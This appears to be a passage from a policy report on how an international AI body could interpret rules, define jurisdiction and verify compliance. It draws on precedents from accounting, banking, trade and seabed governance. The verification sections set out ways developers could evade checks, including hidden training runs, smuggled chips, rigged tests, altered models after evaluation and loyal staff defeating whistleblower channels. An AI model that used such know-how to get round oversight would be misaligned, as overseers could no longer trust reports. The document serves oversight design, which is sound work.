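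A compute rule could easily lead to the same dispute. Suppose the forty states require "a report on every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP". A body might conclude that it may only check the reports it receives, or that it may also look for unreported runs. One sentence in the original text could settle the point, but adding it would be much harder after somebody had found a hidden data centre.

### Accounting questions

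The IFRS Foundation is a private non-profit organisation whose accounting standards most countries require or permit for listed companies. The United States is the main exception and uses its own standards for domestic companies. Under the Foundation's *Due Process Handbook* (2026), anyone may send a question to its Interpretations Committee. The Committee first decides whether the question justifies changing the rules. The question must have a widespread effect, with companies treating the same transaction differently or likely to do so, and must be narrow enough to resolve efficiently.

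If the standards already give an adequate basis for an answer, the Committee publishes an "agenda decision", which explains why it will not change the rules and usually explains how the existing ones apply. It first publishes a draft for comment, normally for 60 days, and debates it in public. An agenda decision cannot add or change a requirement, but companies must follow its explanation and are entitled to "sufficient time" to adjust. To fill a gap in the rules, the Committee can write a formal Interpretation, which becomes part of the standards only if the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes them, ratifies it by a supermajority.

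The legal status of the IFRS Interpretations Committee's agenda decisions used to be vague. The IFRS Foundation called them "helpful, informative and persuasive", and some accountants were unsure whether they had to follow them. A 2020 revision dropped the phrase. David Hardidge, a financial reporting expert quoted by the Australian accounting magazine INTHEBLACK, calls the decisions mandatory "by implication". National regulators handle enforcement, and the Committee cannot fine a company or order it to restate its accounts.

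A December 2019 decision on how to measure the length of a lease that either side could end by giving notice supported sceptics of the procedure. Mazars' *Beyond the GAAP no.139* (2019) observed that a bare majority could declare a standard clear even when almost half of the Committee's experts disagreed. The 2020 revision partly addressed this concern. The Board now considers every agenda decision before publication, and four objections stop it, as IAS Plus' *IFRS Foundation publishes revised Due Process Handbook* (2020) explains. The Board has 14 seats, so fewer than a third of its members can stop a decision.

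The Board has amended a standard instead of publishing the Committee's interpretation of it. In September 2021 the Committee proposed that a company owed money by electronic transfer should record the cash when it arrives, not when the customer starts the payment. Companies objected that this would disrupt long-standing practice. The decision went to the Board for possible objection, according to *IFRS Interpretations Committee Summary of Announcements* (2022), a paper for FRAB, which advises the British government on public-sector accounts. The Board took over the question and in May 2024, more than two and a half years after the proposal, amended the standard to give companies an option for some electronic payments they make.

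The Committee also declines some questions. FRAB's *IFRS Interpretations Committee update* (2025) lists three decisions from April 2025, including one on when schools should record income from tuition fees, and reports that the Committee found none of the three matters widespread. British officials then decided separately whether each decision required changes for public bodies. This division of labour would suit governments that want common interpretations without a shared enforcement body.

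Accounting is the closest of the four cases to compute reporting. A company calculates a figure from its own records under rules that leave room for judgement, and an outsider checks the result. Tarn's dispute about whether 44 days of writing practice problems belong in its training total resembles an accountant's decision about which project a cost belongs to. But thousands of companies have leases, while only a handful of developers train models above 10²⁶ FLOP. A test of "widespread effect" that counted companies would reject most questions about frontier models, so an AI body would need to count the governments a disagreement affects.

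The IFRS Foundation's newer sustainability standards have no interpretations committee. When the Foundation consulted on its procedures, many respondents recommended creating one or considering it, according to its staff paper *Finalising the amendments*. These respondents chose to reply and may not be typical, but their responses suggest that people who apply technical standards want somewhere to send their questions.

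### Bank rules and peer grades

The Basel Committee brings together central banks and bank supervisors to write minimum rules, including how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Its decisions have "no legal force" (Basel Committee, 2025), so members put the rules into their own laws. Since 2012, teams of experts from other members have compared these laws with the committee's rules.

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) explains how the Committee checks a country's rules against the Basel standards. Assessors go through the text line by line, use data from a sample of banks to estimate how much each difference matters, and assign one of four grades. The assessed country can comment on the draft but takes no part in approving it. The other members approve reports by consensus, with any dissent recorded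 in a footnote. An assessment takes about a year.

Some interpretation comes out of these reviews. When an assessment finds an unclear provision, the Committee can amend the standard or publish an answer drafted by experts as a "frequently asked question". Assessors may use these answers to understand the text but cannot mark a country down solely for departing from one. If the Committee sets an issue aside for clarification during an assessment, a later answer does not change the published grade.

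The assessments have changed national rules. By the end of 2016, assessors had found more than 1,000 deviations, and members had corrected the large majority of them during the assessments, according to the Basel Committee (2016). Indonesia, for example, amended its capital rules that year and received the second-highest grade. The total includes minor differences, and a country has an obvious reason to correct deviations before the cut-off date for its grade. Creating that incentive is much of the point of publishing grades, but the corrections are weaker evidence of how governments treat deviations they want to keep.

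The European Union exempts certain derivatives from a capital charge that covers losses when a trading partner's creditworthiness falls. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union concluded* (2014) gave that part of the EU's rules the lowest grade, "non-compliant", and the EU as a whole the second-lowest. The United States did one grade better overall, and Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* noted that every other member reviewed by then had received the top grade. The EU's own banking authority, the EBA, recommended removing the exemptions in 2019, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA recommends removal of CVA exemptions in updated Basel III impact assessment*. The EU still excludes some of these transactions, and the EBA's *Peer Review Follow-up Report* (2025) covers how supervisors monitor the resulting risk.

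Members have also been late to implement the final part of the post-2008 reforms, which was due to take effect in January 2023. By the end of September 2026, three-quarters of members had published all the rules and 47% had completed implementation, according to the Basel Committee (2026). Assessors do not expect to publish grades for the EU and the United States on the revised capital calculations until the second quarter of 2029.

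Hugh Carney (2025), writing for the American Bankers Association, criticizes the method and wants assessors to look at substance over form and give credit for the strictness of the US system. The November 2025 handbook repeatedly tells assessors to put substance first, but it does not let strict rules in one area make up for a gap in another. An AI body would face the same request for credit from any government that tested unusually thoroughly for hacking but had no rule on biology.

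Banking resembles AI evaluation more closely than accounting does. Many banks estimate the risk of their loans with their own models, and two banks can reach different figures for similar loans, just as competent evaluators can reach different scores for the same model. The country reviews do not detect these differences, because assessors read regulations and do not check how banks apply them. A similar AI programme would quickly show that one government counts synthetic data towards compute totals and another does not, but it would not detect an evaluator who stopped looking for a model's best performance too early.

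### The trade court

The Appellate Body had the strongest powers of the four. From 1995 until December 2019, when one government accused another of breaking WTO rules, a panel ruled first, and either side could appeal to the Appellate Body on points of law. The result became binding unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it.

The United States objected that the judges on the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body had exceeded their mandate. The US Trade Representative's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) argues that the body missed its 90-day deadline for appeals, let judges finish cases after their terms had ended, and treated its earlier rulings as precedents. The United States objected more strongly that the body had created obligations governments never negotiated.

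A dispute over "zeroing" shows what that last complaint meant in practice. Suppose a fair price for a foreign company's steel is $100 a tonne, and the company sells one tonne in America for $90 and another for $110. On average it has not undercut the fair price. American officials counted the first sale as $10 of unfair pricing and the second as zero. That gave a margin of 5% ($10 on $200 of sales), which justified a tariff. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against the practice. The United States replied that the treaty did not forbid it and required judges to accept a national authority's method if the text permitted more than one reading, but the judges found that the text permitted only one.

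Defenders of the Appellate Body blame vague treaty text, a lack of resources and the flexibility involved in interpreting any treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020) calls the USTR report "sophomoric" and attributes it to a wish to keep imposing protectionist measures, adding that the United States has lost more cases than any other country. The Appellate Body did miss deadlines, and the complaint about them is fair. The charge of overreach is harder to judge because it depends on whether the treaty text was ambiguous, which the judges themselves had to decide.

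Appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body require consensus, so the United States was able to block new members on its own. By December 2019 only one member remained, too few to hear a case. The body now has no judges, so a government that loses a case can leave the ruling unresolved by appealing it. A WTO official counted 25 such "appeals into the void" in Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). In one, the United States appealed a September 2020 panel ruling that its tariffs on China were unlawful, and kept the tariffs (도, *이러려고 7년을 막았나…美 반대로 전원공석인 WTO 상소기구, 슈퍼301조 발동시 제동장치 없어*). In February 2026 it appealed a ruling on its tax credits at the same meeting where it blocked appointments for the 95th time (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

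The United States blocked the selection of WTO Appellate Body members for the 100th time on 25 September 2026 (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). In April, it said that its fundamental concerns remained unaddressed (USTR, 2026, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*). The EU regards a fully functioning dispute settlement system as a key priority.

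As a partial substitute, some governments have set up an interim arrangement in which they promise to take appeals against each other to arbitrators. It had 61 members in March 2026 and had resolved two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The United States is not a member. Governments still bring disputes to panels, with 55 new cases by October 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). The WTO's head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls the idea that the system has stopped working its "most frustrating myth", though she concedes that people are right to worry about the appeals.

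Of the four subjects, trade is the least similar to a model test, because trade cases concern government measures and usually money. They would be more similar if governments used evaluations to keep out each other's models. A developer whose model passed at home and failed abroad would suspect protectionism, and its government would want a ruling.

### Who can overrule the interpreter?

Both the WTO treaty and the accounting handbook forbid interpreters from adding to the rules. The ban did not prevent the dispute over the Appellate Body, because judges who think the text already contains an obligation do not believe they are adding one. In accounting, the people who wrote the standard review each interpretation before it takes effect, and a minority of them can send it back, a check that trade lacked.

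WTO members could correct the judges by adopting their own interpretation with a three-quarters vote, but they have never done so. In a body of forty states, the same rule would require 30 votes to correct one interpretation, while a consensus rule on appointments would let a single state disable the body. An unhappy member would therefore have more reason to attack the institution than the ruling. A designer could reverse this incentive by letting, say, 12 of the forty states suspend an interpretation until the next conference, and by keeping interpreters in office until members elect successors by majority vote. Twelve is the same proportion as the accounting Board's four in 14, rounded up. A higher threshold would make interpretations more stable.

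A body could also limit the damage by choosing which questions it answers. Whether synthetic data counts towards a total is narrow enough to settle the way accounting interpreters do. If a question depended on a policy choice that the text left open, such as how to treat doubtful scores, the body could return it to the members, much as the IFRS committee can refer a gap in a standard to the accounting Board.

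Publishing reasons also helps, though this would be harder for AI evaluations. The accounting committee can withhold commercially sensitive papers but expects to do so rarely, whereas an AI body ruling on a test of biological knowledge would always have to withhold the test questions. It could publish its reading of the rule and the facts it relied on, and let a few cleared experts from member governments see the withheld material.

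The four cases cannot establish that binding rulings destroy institutions while advice does not, because the stakes and the position of the strongest member may explain the outcomes as much as the legal force of the answers does. The Appellate Body ruled on measures that mattered to powerful industries. The accounting committee has never had to rule against a large American industry at home, because the United States does not use its standards domestically. The IAEA's wider reading survived partly because the United States supported it.

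The EU's response to its "non-compliant" grade is the more useful comparison. The EU kept the exemption for more than a decade after the grade, but it stayed in the Basel system and corrected other problems. Tolerating an exemption like this is probably worthwhile in banking, because improvements by many members add up. It could be a poor trade-off for frontier AI, where one government's refusal to follow an interpretation might exempt several of the few developers the rule was meant to cover.

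## Who would fall under the body's jurisdiction?

A body's jurisdiction covers the states, companies, places and activities it may apply its rules to. An AI body could deal only with governments, which would then regulate their own companies, or it could deal directly with developers and data centres. If a developer failed to file a compute report, the first kind of body would write to the developer's home government and the second to the developer itself.

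Most international bodies have jurisdiction over states rather than companies, because treaties bind the states that join them and companies don't sign treaties. A few bodies have direct authority over companies.

### A body with power over companies

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. A company needs a contract with the Authority to explore there, and must let the Authority's inspectors board its vessels and examine its equipment and records (International Seabed Authority, 2023). The Authority can issue warnings, impose monetary penalties, and suspend or end the contract. It supervises only 22 contractors (International Seabed Authority, *Exploration Contracts*), and an AI body would also supervise a small group.

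The Authority got these powers because no state owns the deep seabed. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats it as the common heritage of mankind, so governments could put an international body in charge of it without giving up territory. Companies accept inspection because they want its contracts.

Even so, the Authority depends on states. Every private contractor needs a sponsoring state that has joined the Convention, and that state must do its best, through its own laws, to make the contractor comply. Inspectors may also need a government's permission to enter a contractor's offices. The Authority's legal and technical commission warned in 2015 that contractors could face "a duplicative regulatory and financial burden" because the division of work between the Authority and sponsoring states was unclear.

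Companies under an international body's direct authority can also sue it. Two subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, objected when the International Seabed Authority singled them out for possible non-compliance without telling them why. On 18 July 2026 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the tribunal for such cases, ordered the Authority to follow due process and give the subsidiaries the information they needed to respond, but declined to suspend its inquiries. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026), these were the first contentious cases the Chamber had heard under the seabed rules of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. An AI body that made findings against developers would need a similar tribunal, which would make its inquiries take longer.

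The Metals Company has also applied for a permit to mine in international waters from the United States, which has not joined the Convention. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expects a decision by mid-December. Alberts and Alegría's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* reports that companies have sought or received American rights to an area of the Pacific's main mining zone about half the size of the one the Authority has designated for mining there, and that some of the claims overlap. The Authority therefore has less control over companies once a government outside the agreement offers them another licence.

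An AI body would be in a weaker position, because data centres stand on national territory and developers need no international contract to use them. States could create a similar incentive by selling advanced chips only to developers that accept inspection. The European Commission can already fine developers directly under the AI Act, but it can rely on the EU's shared legal order.

### Five grounds for authority

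If the body worked through governments, the treaty would have to say which government answers for which developer. States generally have authority over their own territory and nationals, and they also claim some authority, more controversially, over conduct abroad that affects them at home. That gives five possible grounds for regulating a frontier model:

| Ground | What it covers | How a developer could avoid it |
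|---|---|---|
| Developer's headquarters | All the developer's work, in any country | Move the parent company |
| Place of training | Every run on that state's territory | Train elsewhere, or split the run |
| Data centre's owner | Runs on that company's machines, in any country | Rent from someone else |
| Place of sale | Any developer that supplies the market | Stay out of the market, or keep the model in-house |
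| Where harm falls | Anyone who causes damage there | Stay abroad, beyond the reach of its courts |

Suppose a company called Tarn has its headquarters in country A and trains a model on chips in country B, which it rents from another company based in country D. Tarn sells access to the model in country C and publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Someone in country E downloads the weights and runs the model. The training run took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the treaty requires each state to report every run above 10²⁶ FLOP "within its jurisdiction" but doesn't define that phrase.

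On the widest reading, A, B, C and D must all report the run. If the body added up their reports, it would record 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10²⁶. The reports might also give different figures, because the data centre's owner knows how long the chips ran but may not know about synthetic data that Tarn generated elsewhere. A common reference number for each run would prevent double counting, and the body could use the overlapping reports to compare Tarn's figure with the owner's. E has nothing to report unless harm occurs there, and by then a report would come too late to help.

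Narrower readings create gaps. The table shows who would report under four possible rules. In the last column, Tarn splits the run equally between B and another country, renting compute for the second half from a different owner, so each host handles only 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Rule | All states have joined | A has not joined | B has not joined | Run split in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any ground counts | A, B, C, D | B, C, D | A, C, D | A, C |
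| Headquarters only | A | Nobody | A | A |
| Place of training only | B | B | Nobody | Nobody |
| A first, then B, then C | A | B | A | A |

The fourth rule produces one report in every case, so it would require the least work of the sensible choices. But it relies first on the government with the most reason to accept a low figure from its own company. The treaty could reduce that risk by requiring B to send the body the rental records whenever A files the report.

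None of these rules covers what happens after the download. If the person in E uses 10²⁴ FLOP to adapt the model for hacking, that run is far below the threshold, so no state has to report it.

### How states already reach across borders

Governments already use several of these grounds without seeking each other's permission. The EU's AI Act relies on the place of sale, so it applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative inside it. Supplying a model free of charge counts if it is part of a commercial activity, so Tarn could not avoid the Act by giving the weights away there.

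The United States relies on the origin of the equipment and the nationality of the customer. Since 19 November 2026, anyone supplying advanced chips subject to American export law has needed a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to give companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries.

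The American rule's limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip and 35% utilisation, 750 chips would do about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. The rule therefore applies to customers too small to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP even after a year of continuous training.

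The rule also covers chips that left the United States long ago. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs a new authorisation if it starts using them for restricted customers. A Malaysian operator that rents enough chips to a Chinese developer may need US permission, even though neither company is American and the rental moves no chips across a border. Operators already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also adds together "linked data centers" that share work, which closes the gap in the last column of the table.

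The licence requirement extends to remote access used to train or supply models for companies from the restricted countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that the bureau has the legal authority for all of this. The bureau had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had supported a bill to extend its powers, which Congress has not passed.

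Host governments are also starting to ask for information. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. An operator could soon have to report the same chips to two governments that have not agreed on a common form.

The most direct ground for jurisdiction is the location of the developer's headquarters. The US Commerce Department used it in its order of 12 June 2026, which took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models, offline for 18 days. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026).

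The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies its most likely basis as a 2018 export control law that lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. Officials had often used such letters for chip sales to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic described the weakness that prompted the order as minor and common to other AI models.

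The department let a few approved organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

A home government can thus cut off a hosted model worldwide in an evening. A permanent body could benefit from that power only if the home government cooperated, because it would have no equivalent of its own.

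### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a way to coordinate these national powers. Their International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies or models, much as international aviation officials audit a country's air safety regulator and leave the airlines to that regulator. The scheme would work in five steps:

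1. Governments agree on minimum standards, which the organisation develops in detail with regulators and industry.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law. One version would require three licences: for developing and deploying models above a compute threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for companies that train large models, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The organisation checks whether the country has adopted the rules and can enforce them, and certifies it if so.
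4. Certified countries refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
5. They also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.

A country without the capacity to inspect its own companies could ask the organisation to do it, but would still impose any penalties itself. In a stronger version of the scheme, countries would have to write the trade restrictions into their own law to be certified. Enforcement would then be automatic unless governments acted to prevent it.

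If country A lost its certificate because it never checked Tarn's reports, country C would have to block Tarn's service, and chip-producing members would stop supplying A. Tarn's competitors in A would suffer too. This would be harsh on those that had complied, but it would give them a reason to lobby their government.

The import ban is the weakest part. Customs officers can turn away an aeroplane, but C would also have to block a toy that a factory elsewhere had designed with Tarn's model, and officers could not identify such a toy by inspecting it. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. They argue the restrictions are compatible on their face with world trade law, under its exceptions for safety and national security, but a country that lost its certificate would probably dispute that.

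Keeping inspections national helps protect trade secrets, which is the main attraction for countries with leading developers. The protection is incomplete, because the organisation's staff may need to know the latest training methods to set a sensible threshold. A government could recommend a standard without explaining it, but other members would have less reason to accept it.

Trager and colleagues also acknowledge that the major powers' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation or nuclear power. If a large market left, the stronger version might collapse as other members dropped their own restrictions. Trager and colleagues point out that air accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold, but better aircraft must explain much of that improvement. Certification would also have the same limitation as the Basel reviews, because a country can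 have good rules and still miss a developer's false report.

### Four hard cases

**Military systems.** Trager and colleagues exclude AI built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence, because they expect arms control to take longer. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army buys Tarn's commercial model and has it adapted for military use only, the adapted system would be exempt from the AI Act, but Trager and colleagues' definition might still cover it, because Tarn built the original for the market.

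Either exemption could hide a large training run, since A's government could take over Tarn's next project and stop reporting it. The treaty could still require A to declare the total compute it exempts, without giving details of the models. Governments might refuse even that, because rivals could use the total to judge the scale of their effort.

**Models used only inside a company.** A developer can use a model for its own research for months without offering it to anyone. No state then has authority based on where the model is sold, and the AI Act largely depends on a model reaching the market. Only A, B and D have grounds to ask about such a model. California's SB 53 covers internal use, which shows that a home state can act. To cover these models, an agreement would have to attach its duties to training or internal use instead of release.

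**Open-weight models.** The June directive worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, people abroad could have kept using their copies. A body could therefore act on an open-weight model only before release, through A, B or D, and a test after release would mainly serve as a warning.

Existing rules treat open-weight models unevenly. The AI Act excuses open-source developers from some paperwork unless their models carry systemic risk. The American rule of January 2025 controlled only closed weights (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025), and the November 2026 rule removed that control (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

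**States outside the agreement.** If A stayed out, members could still reach Tarn through B's data centres, D's ownership of them, the chips inside them or C's market. Each route depends on Tarn needing something from a member. A developer with chips and customers at home would need very little, and if it published its weights, C's citizens could still download the model even if C closed its market.

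## How would the body know whether its standards were followed?

Even if the body knows who must report to it, it still has to tell true reports from false ones. It could draw on seven kinds of evidence, which the table lists roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Evidence | What it shows about an evaluation claim | What it shows about a compute report | What it misses | Works today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
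| Published laws | Whether a duty to test exists | Whether a duty to report exists | Whether anyone complies | Yes, where governments publish |
| Company reports | What the developer says it tested and found | The declared total and method | Omissions and lies | Yes |
| Cloud and chip-sales records | Almost nothing | How many chips a developer had, and for how long | What the chips did; smuggled chips | Partly |
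| Repeat tests by outside evaluators | Whether another team gets a similar score | Nothing | Untested versions and hidden abilities | Yes, if the developer agrees |
| Visits to data centres | Little, unless inspectors can watch the tests | Whether the declared chips are there | Undeclared sites | Yes, but inspectors need permission |
| Devices in or beside chips | Possibly, that the tested model is the released one | How much work the chips did, and perhaps which work | Small runs | Mostly not |
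| Whistleblowers | Rigged or suppressed tests | Hidden runs and sites | Secrets that a small, loyal group keeps | Yes, but nobody can count on a tip |

### Laws, reports and sales records

Published laws are the easiest evidence to collect, but governments do not always publish their rules. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August, so outsiders could not check a company's tests against it.

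Company reports give the body a figure to check and someone to hold responsible for it. For evaluation claims, *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking what the developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. The paper finds that people often use results from GPQA, a respected science test, to support inflated claims about AI reasoning. A careful reader can catch that kind of overstatement in a detailed report, but not a bad result that the developer left out.

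Sales and rental records are harder to falsify because they come from someone other than the developer, but it is still possible. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips. At the speeds used earlier for Tarn's European model, those chips could pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over two months without appearing in any accurate record.

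Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a registry of who owns AI chips and where the chips are in under a year (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so registering new chips would be much easier than finding the millions already sold.

### What outside evaluators need

Repeating a developer's test is the best available check on an evaluation claim, but outside evaluators mostly work on the developer's terms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so an interpreter would have to define the word. The US government's AI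 safety team also lacked both the funding and the access to work inside the labs, according to one of the people who set up the effort in 2023, writing in Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*.

Access improved somewhat in late 2026. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged in September to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

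Evaluators also need the right version of the model. Until recently they often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the developer uses the model internally. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. The company sells evaluations and would benefit from such a rule, but its point about timing is sound, since a developer may use a model for months before releasing it.

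Another problem, raised by Scher and Thiergart, is that developers often change a model after outside evaluators have tested it. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights and software, could expose this because it changes if anyone alters either. If the hash at release matches the hash at testing, the model is the same. Scher and Thiergart consider this kind of check nearly solved in theory, but doubt that current chips are secure enough to stop a determined government from faking a match.

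Access does not ensure a good test, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. An evaluator working inside the company can still choose a test that is too easy or stop looking for the model's best performance too soon. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's arrangements for independent evaluators will produce meaningful oversight.

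### Inspectors, devices and whistleblowers

Inspectors at a data centre could count the chips, check their serial numbers against a registry, and install cameras so that nobody could move the chips unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart think this could start within a year if governments let the inspectors in. But the inspectors would learn little about what the chips were computing.

Inspectors could check a data centre's cabling instead of its code. Training a model on thousands of chips requires the chips to exchange large amounts of data constantly, while answering questions in text does not. A data centre could wire its chips into groups of, say, 128, with only slow connections between groups. It could then serve text to customers but would be very inefficient for a large training run. However, slow connections could also block work with images and video, and developers are getting better at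 training across poorly connected machines.

The fullest plan for combining these checks comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They break verification into four claims that the body must check:

1. The developer did the work it declared.
2. That work met the rules.
3. The developer did no other large job on its declared chips.
4. It has no hidden chips.

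A careful cheat will target the weakest check. If the body would catch a false claim 90% of the time on three of these checks and 30% of the time on the fourth, its chance of catching that cheat is about 30%.

Baker and colleagues then describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check all four claims:

- **Security features inside the chips**, which would keep a signed record of the work each chip did.
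- **Network taps**, which would copy a sample of the data passing between chips so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work.
- **Sensors**, such as power meters, combined with repeating samples of the declared work on separate computers.
- **Whistleblower programmes.**
- **Interviews with staff.**
- **National intelligence agencies.**

To let inspectors check a declared training run, the developer would save copies of its model during training, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen stretches of training between those copies. If 10% of the stretches were false and inspectors reran 30, they would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one false stretch, because 0.9³⁰ is about 4%. This would show that the declared training happened, but not that the developer did no other training.

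The plan therefore relies on compute accounting, in which the body tries to match all large-scale chip use to work it has checked. If the unexplained remainder is too small for a forbidden training run, the developer cannot have done one on those chips. Baker and colleagues chose to account for chips because electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up too little space to find. Their method covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, so it would miss small runs.

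The six layers are also not fully independent. Three independent checks that each catch half of all cheats would together catch 87.5%, but if the same loyal staff could defeat all three, they would together catch only 50%. Loyal staff could defeat both whistleblowing and interviews, and they might also defeat intelligence agencies that rely on the same people.

Whistleblowers could still reveal violations, because large projects involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. Baker and colleagues suggest sending all relevant employees on regular visits of equal length to an office that the inspectors control, so that the employer cannot tell who reported something. They warn that this protection will weaken if AI lets developers do the same work with fewer people.

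### How ready are these methods?

The table compares the two papers' judgements. Scher and Thiergart rated each mechanism for feasibility and estimated how long it would take to develop, counting from late 2024.

| Mechanism | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possible at short notice; reliability unclear | High; under 1 year |
| Chip registry and site visits | Could help expose hidden chips; older chips are hard to trace | High; under 1 year |
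| Power and network readings | Need research, manufacture and installation | High; under 2 years, if inspectors first see the code |
| Repeating samples of work | Needs better defences against faked results | Medium; 1 to 5 years |
| Taps or secure processors beside chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Medium; 2 to 5 years |
| Security inside the chips | Current designs probably not robust | Perhaps 3 to 5 years |

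The papers broadly agree that methods relying on people and paperwork could start soon, while methods relying on chips need years of work. Cost is another reason to start with people and paperwork. If current chips turned out to be insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Sensors could be added to existing chips, but precise readings might require one per chip. One per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

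Research funding for chip monitoring has been small. Baker and colleagues cite $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for a wider group. Estimates of how many years the technology will take assume that somebody does the work. In April 2026, Gomes still treated chip-level checks as something for governments to build, and listed old hardware and checking chips at scale among the difficulties.

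### Checking one compute report

The dispute over Tarn's practice problems shows what compute accounting would involve. Tarn declares that it used 20,000 chips for 116 days to train its model and for 12 days to write practice problems for it, for a total of 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is under the threshold of 10²⁶. It is suspected of having spent 44 days on the practice problems rather than 12.

The cloud provider's records show that Tarn rented the chips for 160 days. Tarn has accounted for 128 of them and says a cooling fault shut the building for the other 32. Tarn paid rent either way, so the records can't show whether that is true. If the chips did run throughout those 32 days, they could have done at most another 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶.

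Tarn's figures imply that the chips ran at 40% of peak speed. If they really ran at 50%, which Baker and colleagues call common in training, they could have finished the declared work in 102 days and spent the other 26 on something else. But if the body always assumed 50%, it would raise false alarms about honest developers with less efficient software.

**Power.** Inspectors can estimate operations from electricity:

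C = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt

If each busy chip draws 650 watts, 20,000 of them draw 13 megawatts and should use about 40 gigawatt-hours over 128 days of work. The meter on the chips' power supply shows 48 gigawatt-hours. The extra 8 would cover about 26 more days of work, during a period when Tarn says the building was shut.

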